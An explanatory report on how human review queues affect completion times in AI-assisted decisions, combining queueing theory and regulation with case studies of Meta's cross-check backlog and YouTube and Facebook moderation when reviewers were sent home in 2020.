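# Human review queues in AI-assisted decisions and their effect on completion times

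## How a human review step changes the time a decision takes

A human review queue is the set of cases waiting for a person to check or decide them after an automated step. Organisations use these queues when they make many decisions and do not leave all of them to software. Social media companies queue flagged posts, benefit agencies queue claims that do not match government records, and archives queue documents that may contain sensitive information. The software runs day and night and usually takes seconds per case, while reviewers work limited hours, take minutes or days per case, and are sometimes absent. The time a decision takes therefore depends largely on the human step, even when software settles nine cases in ten.

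The sequence is much the same across fields. A case arrives, software produces a decision, score or match, and a deferral rule determines whether the case goes to a person. In machine-learning systems, the rule is often a threshold. For example, a model may estimate how likely a post is to break a platform's rules, and posts with estimates above the threshold go to reviewers. Other systems use no machine learning. For example, a program may compare a name, date of birth and number with a register and send any case without an exact match to a person. Deferred cases wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them and approves, changes or reverses the provisional result. Completion time runs from a case's arrival to its final decision, including all waiting.

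Under exception review, only the cases that the machine cannot settle, or that it flags, go to a person. Under full review, a person must approve every case before it takes effect. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and each reviewer can clear 25 in an eight-hour day, or one about every 19 minutes. If the system defers 10% of cases to people, four reviewers exactly match the average inflow and a fifth provides some slack. Full review would take 40 reviewers to match the inflow and 50 to have the same slack. The system with 10% deferral and five reviewers is the running example below.

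### Why organisations add a review step

Organisations usually add human review because a wrongly refused benefit or a gun sold to a prohibited buyer can matter far more than 19 minutes of somebody's time, and a person can often see context, or ask for documents, that the software lacks. Exception review concentrates this effort where the organisation expects the most errors. It works only as well as the deferral rule, because a mistake that the machine makes with high confidence never reaches the queue. Full review gives people a chance to catch those mistakes too, but it takes ten times the labour in the example, most of it spent approving decisions that were already correct.

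The other reason is legal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises, but an organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, a wider package of changes to EU data rules was still being negotiated in July 2026, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

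Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse an output. For most of these systems, nobody has to approve each case. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of Chapter III, the chapter that contains Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

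Colorado has gone furthest in setting a time limit for the review itself. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law covers software that makes, guides or assists decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits, provided the output has more than a trivial influence on the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable, so cases enter the queue at the applicant's request rather than automatically.

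The Colorado attorney general's office set out the details in a draft filed in August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The draft would require an organisation to confirm a request for review within 10 days and answer it within 45, and would bar it from using automated decision technology to assist the reviewer. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the adopted text contains both time limits and the ban. In early December the rules were not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

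These laws affect completion times partly because they exclude the fastest kind of review, a click that confirms whatever the software proposed. A reviewer who meets their requirements clears fewer cases a day. Colorado's statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. California's rules, which take effect on the same day, have a similar test. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business can count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

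The volume of requests matters as much as the length of each review. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected during Colorado's rulemaking that a right to human review of routine operational matters "would overwhelm any realistic compliance regime" and draw staff away from people with serious complaints. This is a forecast by an interested party, but the mechanism is real, and the Colorado Department of Law partly concedes it in its draft rules. The factors that decide whether review is commercially reasonable include the organisation's size and capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers, so a shortage of reviewers can count as a reason not to offer review. However, where the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, review counts as reasonable unless the organisation can prove that it is impossible or could not change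 the outcome.

### What the median leaves out

Organisations often describe their speed with a median, the time within which half of all cases finish. For a system with exception review, the median gives almost no information about the queue. Suppose that a share p of cases, less than half, goes to review, and that every reviewed case takes longer than every automated one. When all cases are ordered from fastest to slowest, the automated ones come first and make up a fraction 1−p of the total. Because this fraction is more than half, the overall median falls among the automated cases. It equals the 0.5/(1−p) quantile of the automated times, and review times do not affect it.

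With 10% of cases in review, the median completion time is the 56th percentile of the automated times. With 40% in review, it is the 83rd percentile, which is still an automated time. If automated answers take 5 seconds and reviews take 3 days, the median is 5 seconds at both review rates, and it would remain 5 seconds if reviews took 3 months.

If one case in ten goes to review and takes 72 hours, and the rest take a few seconds, the mean completion time is about 7.2 hours. No applicant has a wait close to that mean, because most wait seconds and the rest wait days. High percentiles are more informative. With 10% of cases in review, the 95th percentile of all cases is the median of the reviewed cases, and the 99th percentile is the time within which nine in ten reviewed cases finish.

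Once more than half of cases go to review, the median completion time is that of a reviewed case. If p is the share of cases reviewed, the median equals the (p−0.5)/p quantile of review times. This is the 2nd percentile, among the quickest reviews, when 51% of cases are reviewed, the 17th percentile at 60%, and the median review time at 100%. A small change in a deferral rule that raises the review share from 49% to 51% can therefore move the published median from seconds to hours or days, although almost every applicant's experience is unchanged. Likewise, an organisation that lowers its review share from 51% to 49% can report a very large improvement. Reporting separate figures for automated and reviewed cases avoids both distortions.

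### Utilisation and waiting

When a decision takes a long time to complete, most of that time is usually spent waiting. The wait depends mainly on utilisation (conventionally written ρ), which is the work arriving for reviewers divided by the work they can do in the same time. In the running example, 100 cases a day arrive for a team that can clear 125, so utilisation is 80%.

Little's law relates the size of a backlog to the time each case takes. In a system that is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays open. This holds whatever the pattern of arrivals and whatever the order in which reviewers take the cases. If 100 cases arrive each day and each takes 3 days, then 300 cases are open on average. A backlog is often easier to count than a wait is to measure, so the law can also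 be used to estimate the time per case. If 1,000 cases are open and reviewers decide 100 a day, each case takes 10 days on average.

Little's law does not explain why the wait is 3 days and not 30 minutes. For that one needs a model of how cases arrive and how long reviews take. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a classical result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to AI-assisted work that competes for human attention. It treats the team as a single server to which cases come at random moments, and gives the average wait before work on a case begins as a product of three factors:

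mean wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × mean service time

The congestion factor, ρ/(1−ρ), is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 11.5 at 92% and 49 at 98%, and it has no finite value at 100%. It rises steeply because a busy team has little idle time to absorb a cluster of arrivals.

The variability factor contains c², the variance of the service times divided by the square of their mean. If all reviews take the same time, c² is zero and the factor is one half. If review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare, c² and the factor are both 1. If nine reviews in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 102 minutes, the mean is still 19.2 minutes, as in the running example, but the factor is 1.53. Waits are then about 1.5 times as long as in the exponential case and three times as long as with identical reviews, even though the average workload is unchanged,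 because a few very long cases delay all the cases behind them. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, errors that pass review and return as rework are one source of such long cases. Irregular arrivals, such as bursts, also raise the variability factor and lengthen the queue.

The remaining factor is service time, or how long a reviewer spends on each case. Halving it shortens the review and also lowers reviewers' utilisation, which reduces the time cases wait in the queue.

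For a team of several reviewers who share one queue, the Erlang C formula is more exact. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang devised it for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It assumes random arrivals, exponential service times and cases that wait as long as necessary. Let c be the number of reviewers, 5 in the example, and let a be the number that the incoming work would keep busy on average, which is 100/25, or 4. The calculation uses two quantities:

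X = (aᶜ/c!) / (1−ρ)

Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)!

The probability that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives is 42.7/(42.7 + 34.3), or 55%. The mean wait is this probability divided by the spare capacity of 25 cases a day, which gives 0.022 of a working day, or about 11 minutes. The review itself takes 19 minutes on average, so the total is about half an hour.

If the number of cases rises by 15%, review receives 115 a day instead of 100. The reviewers still have time for all of them, at 92% utilisation, but the mean wait rises to about 39 minutes, more than three and a half times as long as before. One reviewed case in twenty waits more than 46 minutes at 100 cases a day, and more than 2 hours and 13 minutes at 115. The table shows the example at other loads. Its last column covers the effect of an outage, which the next part of the section explains.

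| Reviewers present | Cases in review per day | Utilisation | Mean wait before review | Average number waiting | Working days to clear a 10-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 60% | 2 minutes | 0.4 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 80% | 11 minutes | 2.2 | 40 |
| 5 | 115 | 92% | 39 minutes | 9.3 | 115 |
| 5 | 120 | 96% | 87 minutes | 22 | 240 |
| 4 | 100 | 100% | no limit | no limit | never |

With one reviewer absent, capacity falls to 100 cases a day, exactly the average inflow. This leaves no spare capacity, so the wait grows without limit for as long as the absence lasts. Reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet morning to handle cases that arrive in a busy afternoon, so every cluster of arrivals adds to the backlog, which shrinks only when fewer cases than usual happen to arrive. The growth is slow and erratic at first. With two reviewers absent, the backlog grows quickly and steadily,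 by 25 cases a day. A single day's absence does little harm, but an organisation that plans for full attendance will have a growing queue during every long spell of illness or leave.

Larger pools of reviewers have shorter waits at the same utilisation. Under the same formula, if a pool of 50 reviewers received all 1,000 cases, again at 80% utilisation, the mean wait would be about ten seconds, because all 50 would rarely be busy at once. An organisation that pays for enough staff can therefore review every case with little queueing, but the review itself would still raise the median completion time in this system from 5 seconds to about 13 minutes. Small specialist desks can have long queues even though they handle few cases. Splitting one team into several by language or subject may improve the quality of decisions, but it lengthens waits.

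All these figures are based on the assumption that reviewers work at the same pace whatever the backlog, which is doubtful. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay that each extra minute of checking causes for everyone else in the queue. As congestion grows, this reviewer lets more cases pass unchecked and spends less time on the rest. They deduced this for a rational reviewer rather than observing it in real ones, but it is a reason to be wary when a team's completion times stay level while its workload rises, because the reviews may have become less thorough.

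### Opening hours and outages

According to the Erlang C result, a team at 80% utilisation should finish a case in half an hour, but reviews in many real systems take days, like the 3-day reviews in the discussion of the median. Congestion from random arrivals is evidently not the main cause of delay in those systems. Reviewers may be waiting for documents or working through an old backlog, or the desk may be closed.

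Availability is the share of time in which the review step can take and finish work. A desk that opens from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If cases arrive at random times around the clock, only 24% of them arrive while it is open. The others wait up to 16 hours on a weeknight or up to 64 hours over a weekend for it to reopen. Averaged over all cases, including those that arrive during opening hours, the wait until a reviewer is present is about 15 hours, more than 80 times the 11 minutes due to congestion. A weekend shift can shorten this wait, but faster software or quicker reviews cannot.

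Opening hours also affect utilisation. The running example has so far assumed that cases arrive only on the team's working days. If 100 cases arrive for review every day of the week, but the five reviewers work only five days, the team receives 700 cases a week and can review 625. Utilisation is then 112%, not 80%, and the backlog grows by 75 cases a week. The calculation has to cover the whole week, because a manager who compares Tuesday's arrivals with Tuesday's decisions would see a team with time to spare and might not understand where the backlog comes from.

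An outage is a longer loss of availability, from a strike, a computer failure, a government shutdown or an epidemic. Its effects outlast it. Suppose that review stops completely for D days while cases go on arriving at their usual rate. When the team returns, it must deal with the new arrivals as well as the accumulated ones, and only its spare capacity reduces the backlog. The time needed to clear it is the number of accumulated cases divided by the spare capacity, or

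recovery time = D × ρ/(1−ρ)

The congestion factor also affects how long the queue takes to recover from an outage. In the running example, a 10-day outage leaves a backlog of 1,000 cases. The team can review 25 more cases a day than arrive, so it needs 40 days to clear the backlog. At 92% utilisation the same outage takes 115 days to clear, and at 50% it takes 10. Temporary staff shorten the recovery because all of their work goes into the backlog. Two extra reviewers would raise the spare capacity from 25 cases a day to 75 and cut the recovery from 40 days to about 13.

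If reviewers take the oldest cases first, the delay falls linearly from 10 days for a case that arrived as the outage began to zero for one that arrives 50 days later. A case that arrives on the day the team returns still waits 8 days because 1,000 others are ahead of it. In total, 5,000 cases are delayed by an average of 5 days. The overall median stays at 5 seconds throughout these 50 days because nine in ten cases never go to a reviewer.

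The mean can also mislead if it covers only finished cases. During the outage no reviewed cases finish, so the mean completion time for that week falls to 5 seconds, the system's lowest ever. It rises when the reviewers return and start closing old cases, even though the service is then improving. Tracking the number and age of open cases avoids this problem.

### What happens to a case in the meantime

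The kind of harm a delay does depends on what happens to a case while it waits for review or when its time runs out. By default, an organisation can hold the case, let it through, or apply the machine's decision.

When a case is held, nothing takes effect until a person decides. For example, an agency does not pay a claim, or an archive does not release a document. The delay can cause severe hardship for an applicant who has no other income. Every outage adds its full length to the completion time.

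If a flagged case is let through before review, the post stays online or the sale goes ahead. The applicant hardly notices the queue, but the people the check was meant to protect bear the risk. If the reviewer later finds a problem, somebody has to undo the result, which may be difficult or impossible.

Some systems apply the software's decision immediately, such as removing a video or closing an account, and a person reviews it afterwards or only on appeal. Decisions then take effect as quickly for everyone as in a fully automated system, but people affected by a wrong decision live with the error while their case waits in the queue. The formal completion time, which runs until the final decision, can therefore be much longer than the time until the software's decision takes effect.

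In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law tried to move cases out of this last category by requiring organisations, where possible, to suspend an adverse outcome until the human review is complete. How much a suspension helps depends on what the person had before. A tenant whose landlord declines to renew a lease could stay on during the review, but an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan would still have no loan. Only the 45-day limit protects that applicant from a slow queue.

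Some systems apply a default outcome to any case not reviewed within a time limit. This caps the wait and can stop a queue from growing indefinitely, but it leaves some cases unreviewed. If two of the five reviewers in the example are absent, the remaining three can clear 75 of each day's 100 cases, so in the long run at least a quarter of the cases must receive the default outcome. A longer time limit makes people wait longer without lowering that minimum. Completion times in these systems are therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases that timed out.

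### Comparing reviewed and automated cases

Subtracting the typical automated time from the typical reviewed time can overstate the delay caused by human review, because a deferral rule picks out unusual cases, which tend to be slow anyway. They have missing documents or contradictory records, or they raise a question that the rules do not clearly answer. In the earlier illustration, the subtraction gives a delay of 3 days less 5 seconds. But suppose that a typical flagged claim lacks a document that the applicant needs 2 days to supply, and that neither a person nor an automated system could have decided the claim without it. Review then accounts for only 1 of the 3 days.

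Bartolucci and Vivo's model assumes that each task is assigned to the manual or the AI-assisted route before anyone has seen any sign of how difficult it is. Both routes therefore receive the same mix of tasks, and any difference in their times is due to the route. Real deferral rules send doubtful cases to reviewers, so a difference in times may also reflect the difficulty of the cases. This selection affects overturn rates too. If reviewers reverse 30% of the decisions that reach them, that does not mean the software is wrong in 30% of all cases, because the rule selected the doubtful ones.

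For a better comparison, an organisation can send a small random sample of ordinary cases to review and time them, although reviewers may handle easy cases quickly, which would make the sample a poor guide to hard ones. It can also compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, which are nearly alike except for the route, but the result applies only to borderline cases. To separate the waiting caused by the queue from the waiting the case would have involved anyway, it can record when the case entered the queue, when a reviewer opened it, when the reviewer asked for more information and when the answer came. Colorado's draft would have organisations keep timestamps for each review and a written justification of the result. Where no such records exist, the best evidence often comes from a sudden change in the number of reviewers while the cases stay much the same.

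## Meta's extra review for prominent accounts

Cross-check is a system in which Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews certain posts a second time before removing them. Software or a human moderator has already judged that these posts break the rules, and Meta would normally delete them or cover them with a warning screen. Under cross-check, it puts them in a queue for human review instead. The posts stay online during the wait, and people can still view and share them, so the delay favours whoever posted them.

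Meta has used some form of cross-check since 2013, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, drawing on documents from former employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check exempted influential users from normal moderation. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions and whose policy recommendations are not binding. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes the queue in detail. Its figures come from Meta, which answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions in full.

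At the time, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if 99% were correct, a million a day would be mistakes. Cross-check deals with only one kind of mistake, the removal of a post that broke no rule, and covers a tiny part of the total. In late 2021, Meta put the number of cross-check reviews at several thousand a day.

### The two routes

On the first route, whenever Meta is about to act on a post from an account on one of its lists, the post goes to review. In October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. They included politicians, government bodies, news organisations, celebrities, large advertisers and human rights defenders. Until April 2024, Meta called this route Early Response Secondary Review.

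A post on the list route can go through five reviews, including the one that first flagged it. A regional team that knows the language and the country does the second review. If that team also finds a violation, the post goes to the Early Response Team, the first group with the authority to remove it. This team knows the policies in more depth and can make exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts, but it relies on the regional team for translation and local context. It can bring in policy, legal and communications staff for a fourth review, and a few cases go on to Meta's global leadership for a fifth. If reviewers at any stage find no violation, the process ends and the post stays up. The route has no time limit, so the post remains online however long the reviews take.

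Meta introduced the second route, General Secondary Review, in 2021 and extended it to all users in early 2022. An algorithm called cross-check ranker scores each post that Meta is about to act on. The score depends on how sensitive the topic and the account are, how severe the penalty would be, how many people the post is likely to reach and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. High-scoring posts wait for a regional team or, in some cases, for contract reviewers, whose decision is usually final.

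Meta does not guarantee a review for posts in the ranked queue. Its regional teams review posts from listed accounts first and use any remaining capacity for this queue. The ranker keeps adding newer posts, some of them ahead of those already waiting. If nobody reviews a post within two to four days, it times out and Meta applies the original decision.

### How long decisions took

Meta's internal goal for the regional team's review on the list route was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. A low-severity post could therefore stay online for five days before the Early Response Team saw it, even if the regional team met the goal. The mean time to a final decision was more than five days. It was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait Meta disclosed to the Oversight Board was 222 days.

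Apart from the longest wait, these results are means. A median would have let the Board tell whether the whole queue was slow or only a minority of posts were. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts receive a decision after one day and the other 10 after 45 days. The mean is 5.4 days, but the median is one day. Reviewers handle most posts quickly and leave the rest waiting, so a better order of work might fix the problem. If every post instead took between five and six days, the mean would be about the same and the median would be close to it. The whole queue would then be slow, and Meta would need more reviewers or fewer stages.

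The United States and Canada together supplied 42% of the posts reviewed on the list route. If the United States alone supplied 38%, its 12-day mean would account for about 4.6 days of the overall mean. If the overall mean was only slightly above five days, posts from everywhere else would then have waited about one day on average. Either most other countries had short waits, the figures cover different periods, or the overall mean, reported as "more than five days", was well above five. If most other countries did have short waits, the delay was concentrated in a few national queues, of which the American one was by far the largest. Small regional teams are prone to long waits, as the Erlang C results would predict, but small size is unlikely to explain the delay in the United States.

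Meta said the longest waits were for posts it had classed as low severity, such as suspected spam, because reviewers took potential hate speech and other serious cases first. If so, the average times overstate the harm. But they may also understate how long rule-breaking posts stayed up, because a post leaves the queue after one extra review if the regional team clears it, but goes through at least two before Meta removes it. Separate times for cleared and removed posts would show which effect was larger.

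### Views before removal

Meta told the Oversight Board that "most views happen when content is fresh". Most of the harm from a delay therefore occurs in its first hours or days, and a post removed after 12 days may do little more damage than one removed after five.

The best-known example comes from the older, purely list-based version of cross-check. The Brazilian footballer Neymar, whose account had more than 100 million followers, posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The Guardian reported that the video was online for over a day and, according to an internal Meta review, received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before it was removed. Meta blamed a review backlog for the delay. It also told the Board that its only penalty was removing the content, although it would normally have disabled the account.

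If the reported time is right, Meta dealt with this post several times faster than the average listed post in the later figures, yet the post still reached tens of millions of people. The case also casts doubt on the claim that severity determined the order of review. The Board found it hard to see why such images, on such a large account, would not have gone to the front of the queue if Meta had been setting priorities at all. One case cannot show how often this happened, so the Board wanted Meta to count the views that posts received while awaiting review and before Meta removed them.

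### Wrong removals prevented

The benefit of the extra review shows in the overturn rate, meaning here the share of reviewed posts that reviewers decide to leave up. On the list route, this rate varied between 30% and 90% over about a year. On the ranked route, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. In the reviewers' judgement, most of the posts they reached on the ranked route would have been wrongly removed without the extra review.

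When the overturn rate was 90%, the list route protected nine acceptable posts for every violating post it kept online longer. At 30%, it kept more than two violating posts online longer for every acceptable post it protected. The overturn rate doesn't measure how much harm the violating posts did, so it can't show by itself whether protecting the acceptable posts was worth that harm.

The rate also doesn't measure accuracy. Because one favourable finding ends the process, it is easier to clear a post than to remove it. If each reviewer independently misjudged one post in ten, an acceptable post on the list route would come down only if the regional team and the Early Response Team both made a mistake, which would happen 1% of the time. A post that broke the rules would stay up if either team made a mistake, which would happen 19% of the time, almost twice the 10% rate with a single extra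 reviewer. In its own research, Meta named "incorrect overturns", along with delay, as a reason why users saw violating content. The Board received no evidence that Meta measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

The high overturn rate on the ranked route also suggests that many of the posts that timed out were acceptable. The share may have been lower than 70% to 80%, because posts are ranked partly by the chance of a mistake and reviewers tend to see the top of the list. But the ranking depends most on the sensitivity of the topic and the account, so posts further down were not necessarily clearer violations. The Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of the posts that timed out.

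A time-out of two to four days also works poorly for both harmful and acceptable posts. A harmful post stays up while most of its viewers see it. An acceptable post comes down without the second review that the delay was meant to allow if the time-out expires first, and its author may receive a penalty. A shorter limit would reduce the first problem but leave reviewers less time to prevent the second.

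### Priority for listed accounts

Meta told the Board that it wanted a high overturn rate, because a low one would mean it was checking the wrong content. The rate was more consistently high on the ranked route, so by that standard reviewers' time was often better spent there, but listed accounts got priority for review.

A simple model shows what such a priority does when reviewers are scarce. Let C be the number of reviews that a team can complete in a day, L the number of posts from listed accounts and R the number on the ranked route. If L is below C but L and R together exceed it, the share of ranked posts that time out in the long run is

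(L + R − C) / R

Suppose that the team can review 100 posts a day and receives 80 from listed accounts and 60 from the ranker. It reviews all 80 and has time for 20 of the others, so 40 of the 60, or 67%, time out. If the number from listed accounts rises to 90, the team can review only 10 of the ranker's posts, and 83% time out. With an overturn rate of 75% among the posts that time out, wrong removals rise from 30 a day to about 38. The listed accounts may not notice the change, because all their flagged posts still get reviewed.

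Priority also affects how long posts wait. A ranked post that gets a review must first wait for every listed post ahead of it, including those that arrive later. Every surge in listed posts therefore delays ranked posts, but the time-out limits their wait to four days, so a longer surge leaves more ranked posts unreviewed.

The list route had a backlog even though it had priority and most cross-check reviews took place on the ranked route. This was probably in part because the two routes did not share all their reviewers. Contractors reviewed some ranked posts, and each region had its own team, so spare time in one country did not help another. Listed posts that the regional team judged to be violations also had to go to the Early Response Team, which could have been another bottleneck. The regional teams also had other work, including reviewing posts that Meta expected to go viral.

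### Meta's reasons and the Board's objections

Meta defended cross-check as a protection for speech that ordinary moderation handles badly. Its examples included journalists in conflict zones who report on banned organisations, people who repost racist abuse to condemn it, and photographs of breast reconstruction after cancer surgery. Meta also said that the system protected its relations with business partners, and that it generally preferred to leave some violating posts up rather than remove acceptable ones, because of "the perception of censorship".

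The Oversight Board accepted that a company moderating at this scale needs a way to catch wrong removals, but objected that cross-check appeared to serve business interests more than the speakers Meta had cited. Meta had a team to make sure that eligible government officials were on the lists, and it used spending thresholds for some companies, but it had no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and activists most at risk. Priority depended partly on how senior an executive a mistake would involve, and the highest category was for complaints that would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the reviews.

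The Board objected that Meta selected more posts for review than its staff could handle. Meta replied that it had "never intended to operate with a consistent backlog" and that the backlogged content was likely to be low severity. The Board answered that leaving posts up for weeks effectively exempted listed users from the rules. It recommended that Meta hire enough reviewers to end the backlog, put human rights cases and business cases in separate queues, and hide or remove the most severe posts while they waited. It also asked Meta to end the automatic priority for listed accounts and not to shrink the queue by having the ranker select fewer posts.

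### How the backlog ended

A March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021) reported that Meta would carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. Meta was still assessing one and had rejected five. In its detailed reply, it promised to eliminate the backlog on the list route, set time limits for reviews and prepare plans for surges. It named the volume of selected posts as one of the main causes of the backlog, along with sudden events that produced spikes.

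Later that year, the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* reported that Meta had cleared all backlogs on the list route. For 90% of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% lower than in the second half of 2022. A fall of this size would reduce the earlier means from five days to about 5 hours and from 12 days to about 12 hours. These are only illustrations, because the earlier means cover a different period and the Board did not give the times behind the percentage.

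The figure also excludes the slowest tenth of jobs. If nine jobs in ten took 5 hours and the other took 40 days, the mean would be more than four days. Reviews evidently became much faster for most posts, but the figure does not show whether waits like the 222-day one had ended.

Meta would have needed far fewer than 25 times as many reviewers to achieve this. By Little's law, a steady backlog of 1,200 posts means a 12-day wait if a team decides 100 a day. Once temporary staff have cleared the backlog, the same permanent team can decide new posts within hours if it has some spare capacity. A long-standing backlog can therefore cause a long delay even if the staff shortage that created it was small. In its November report on the Board's recommendations, Meta (2023) said it was committed to keeping the backlog at zero growth.

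Once the backlog was gone, the review stages accounted for a larger part of the delay. In the same report, Meta identified two steps in which staff consulted colleagues before acting on a violating post, which could delay enforcement by up to 24 hours. It planned to use these steps less often over the next two quarters. A day is short compared with the earlier averages, but the Neymar video was online for about that long.

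### Changes to lists, staff and routing

The best-publicised reduction was a 55% cut, reported by the Oversight Board, in Meta's list of "technical corrections", which automatically block certain penalties for particular accounts. These involve no review, so the cut had little to do with the queue. Meta also introduced yearly audits of its separate cross-check lists to remove accounts that no longer qualified, but it added accounts to those lists too. By November 2023 it had added its 100 largest advertisers, to prevent wrong decisions from causing losses of revenue. In the second half of 2024 it set up a standard process for staff who work with civil society groups to nominate accounts. Audits reduce the work of list-based review and nominations increase it, so together they could either shorten or lengthen waiting times.

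Meta agreed to aim for reviewers who spoke the language of the post, but warned that it might not be able to provide them at all hours in every time zone. When none was available, a post could wait for one to start work or go sooner to a reviewer who relied on a translation. Meta also trained regional reviewers to apply rules that depend on context, which it had previously reserved for specialists, and had trained most regional teams by November 2023. More posts could then get a full decision at the first human stage, including posts on the ranked route that would never have reached the Early Response Team.

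Meta did not promise to end the priority for listed accounts, but it said it would make the two routes more equal through this training and changes to the ranker, so that the most important ranked posts could go on to the highest level of review. It also considered extending the time-out to the list route during surges, which would have limited the wait for listed accounts but removed the guaranteed review that distinguished them from everyone else.

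Meta made fewer changes to what happens while a post waits. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review and would continue to. It refused to cover other posts with a notice that review was pending, because users who saw the notice could delete the post before the decision and avoid a penalty. Meta also declined to publish the number of views that violating posts received during review. It promised an annual report on cross-check but would not commit to particular measures, such as the median times the Board had requested.

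The main change since then is to a different system, Dynamic Multi Review, in which several reviewers judge the same case and the majority decides. Meta varies the number of reviews according to factors such as how widely a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. According to Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025), the cross-check team asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend protection to more users. On the Board's advice, Meta invested more in Dynamic Multi Review and left highly sensitive material, such as activism and journalism, with its most specialised reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* presents this as part of carrying out the cross-check opinion.

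A majority vote treats the two kinds of mistake more evenly than the list route does, because one favourable finding is no longer enough to keep a post up. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and two matching votes settle a case, the share of correct decisions rises to 97%, but the average case needs about 2.2 reviews instead of one. Wider use of the system will raise utilisation and lengthen the queue unless Meta adds reviewers or selects fewer posts.

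## YouTube and Facebook when reviewers were sent home in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 closed offices around the world, YouTube and Facebook (now Meta) sent home many of the people who decided whether videos and posts broke their rules. This created a natural experiment, because the closures removed much of the human review for reasons unrelated to how well the companies' software worked, while automated review continued.

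YouTube let software remove more videos on its own, and people checked the removals that owners contested. Facebook also automated more, but it still depended on people to review some of the most harmful material. It acted on far fewer posts of that kind than before.

### How the two companies normally worked

YouTube uses machine learning to detect videos that may break its rules. Normally the software sends these videos to human reviewers, who make the decision. Tubefilter (2020) put the number of reviewers at roughly 10,000. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find each quarter that millions of the flagged videos break no rule. These videos are the most at risk of being wrongly removed when software acts alone. The reviewers' decisions also help train the software.

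Facebook had about 15,000 moderators, according to Quartz (2021), many of them employees of outside contractors. They reviewed posts that users had reported and posts that software had detected. Once a reviewer had judged a post, software could apply the decision to identical or nearly identical copies, so the loss of one review could leave many copies online.

### The changes in March

On 16 March, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review. It warned that some of the removed videos would not break its rules and that appeals would take longer. It would not issue strikes, which are penalties against a channel, unless it was highly confident of a violation. It also said that some unreviewed content might not appear in search results, on the home page or in recommendations, a milder default than removal.

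Other review queues at the company slowed down too. On 20 March 2020, YouTube told creators that applications to its partner programme, which lets channels earn money from their videos, would probably take more than a month (YouTube, 2021).

On 16 March, the same day as YouTube's announcement, Facebook said it would send all contract reviewers home. It expected no noticeable effect on users, though it said there might be some slower responses and more mistakes. But three days later, Facebook (2020) wrote that reviews would take longer than normal and that "we will not get to some reports at all". Users could still register disagreement with a removal, but Facebook would probably not look at the post again. It gave full-time employees some of the most sensitive work, including posts about suicide, child safety and terrorism.

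Under these changes, a post that only a user had reported stayed up if nobody reviewed it, but the same platform could remove a post without review if software judged it to be a violation.

### Removing too much or too little

YouTube said it had to choose between under-enforcement and over-enforcement, and it chose over-enforcement. It let software remove videos that nobody had checked, accepting that some of them would not break its rules. The alternative was to remove only what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

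Suppose software flags 100 videos a day, of which 80 break the rules, and reviewers can check only 30. If YouTube removes a video only after a reviewer confirms the violation, about 24 violating videos come down and 56 stay up. If software removes the other 70 without review, those 56 also come down, along with 14 acceptable videos.

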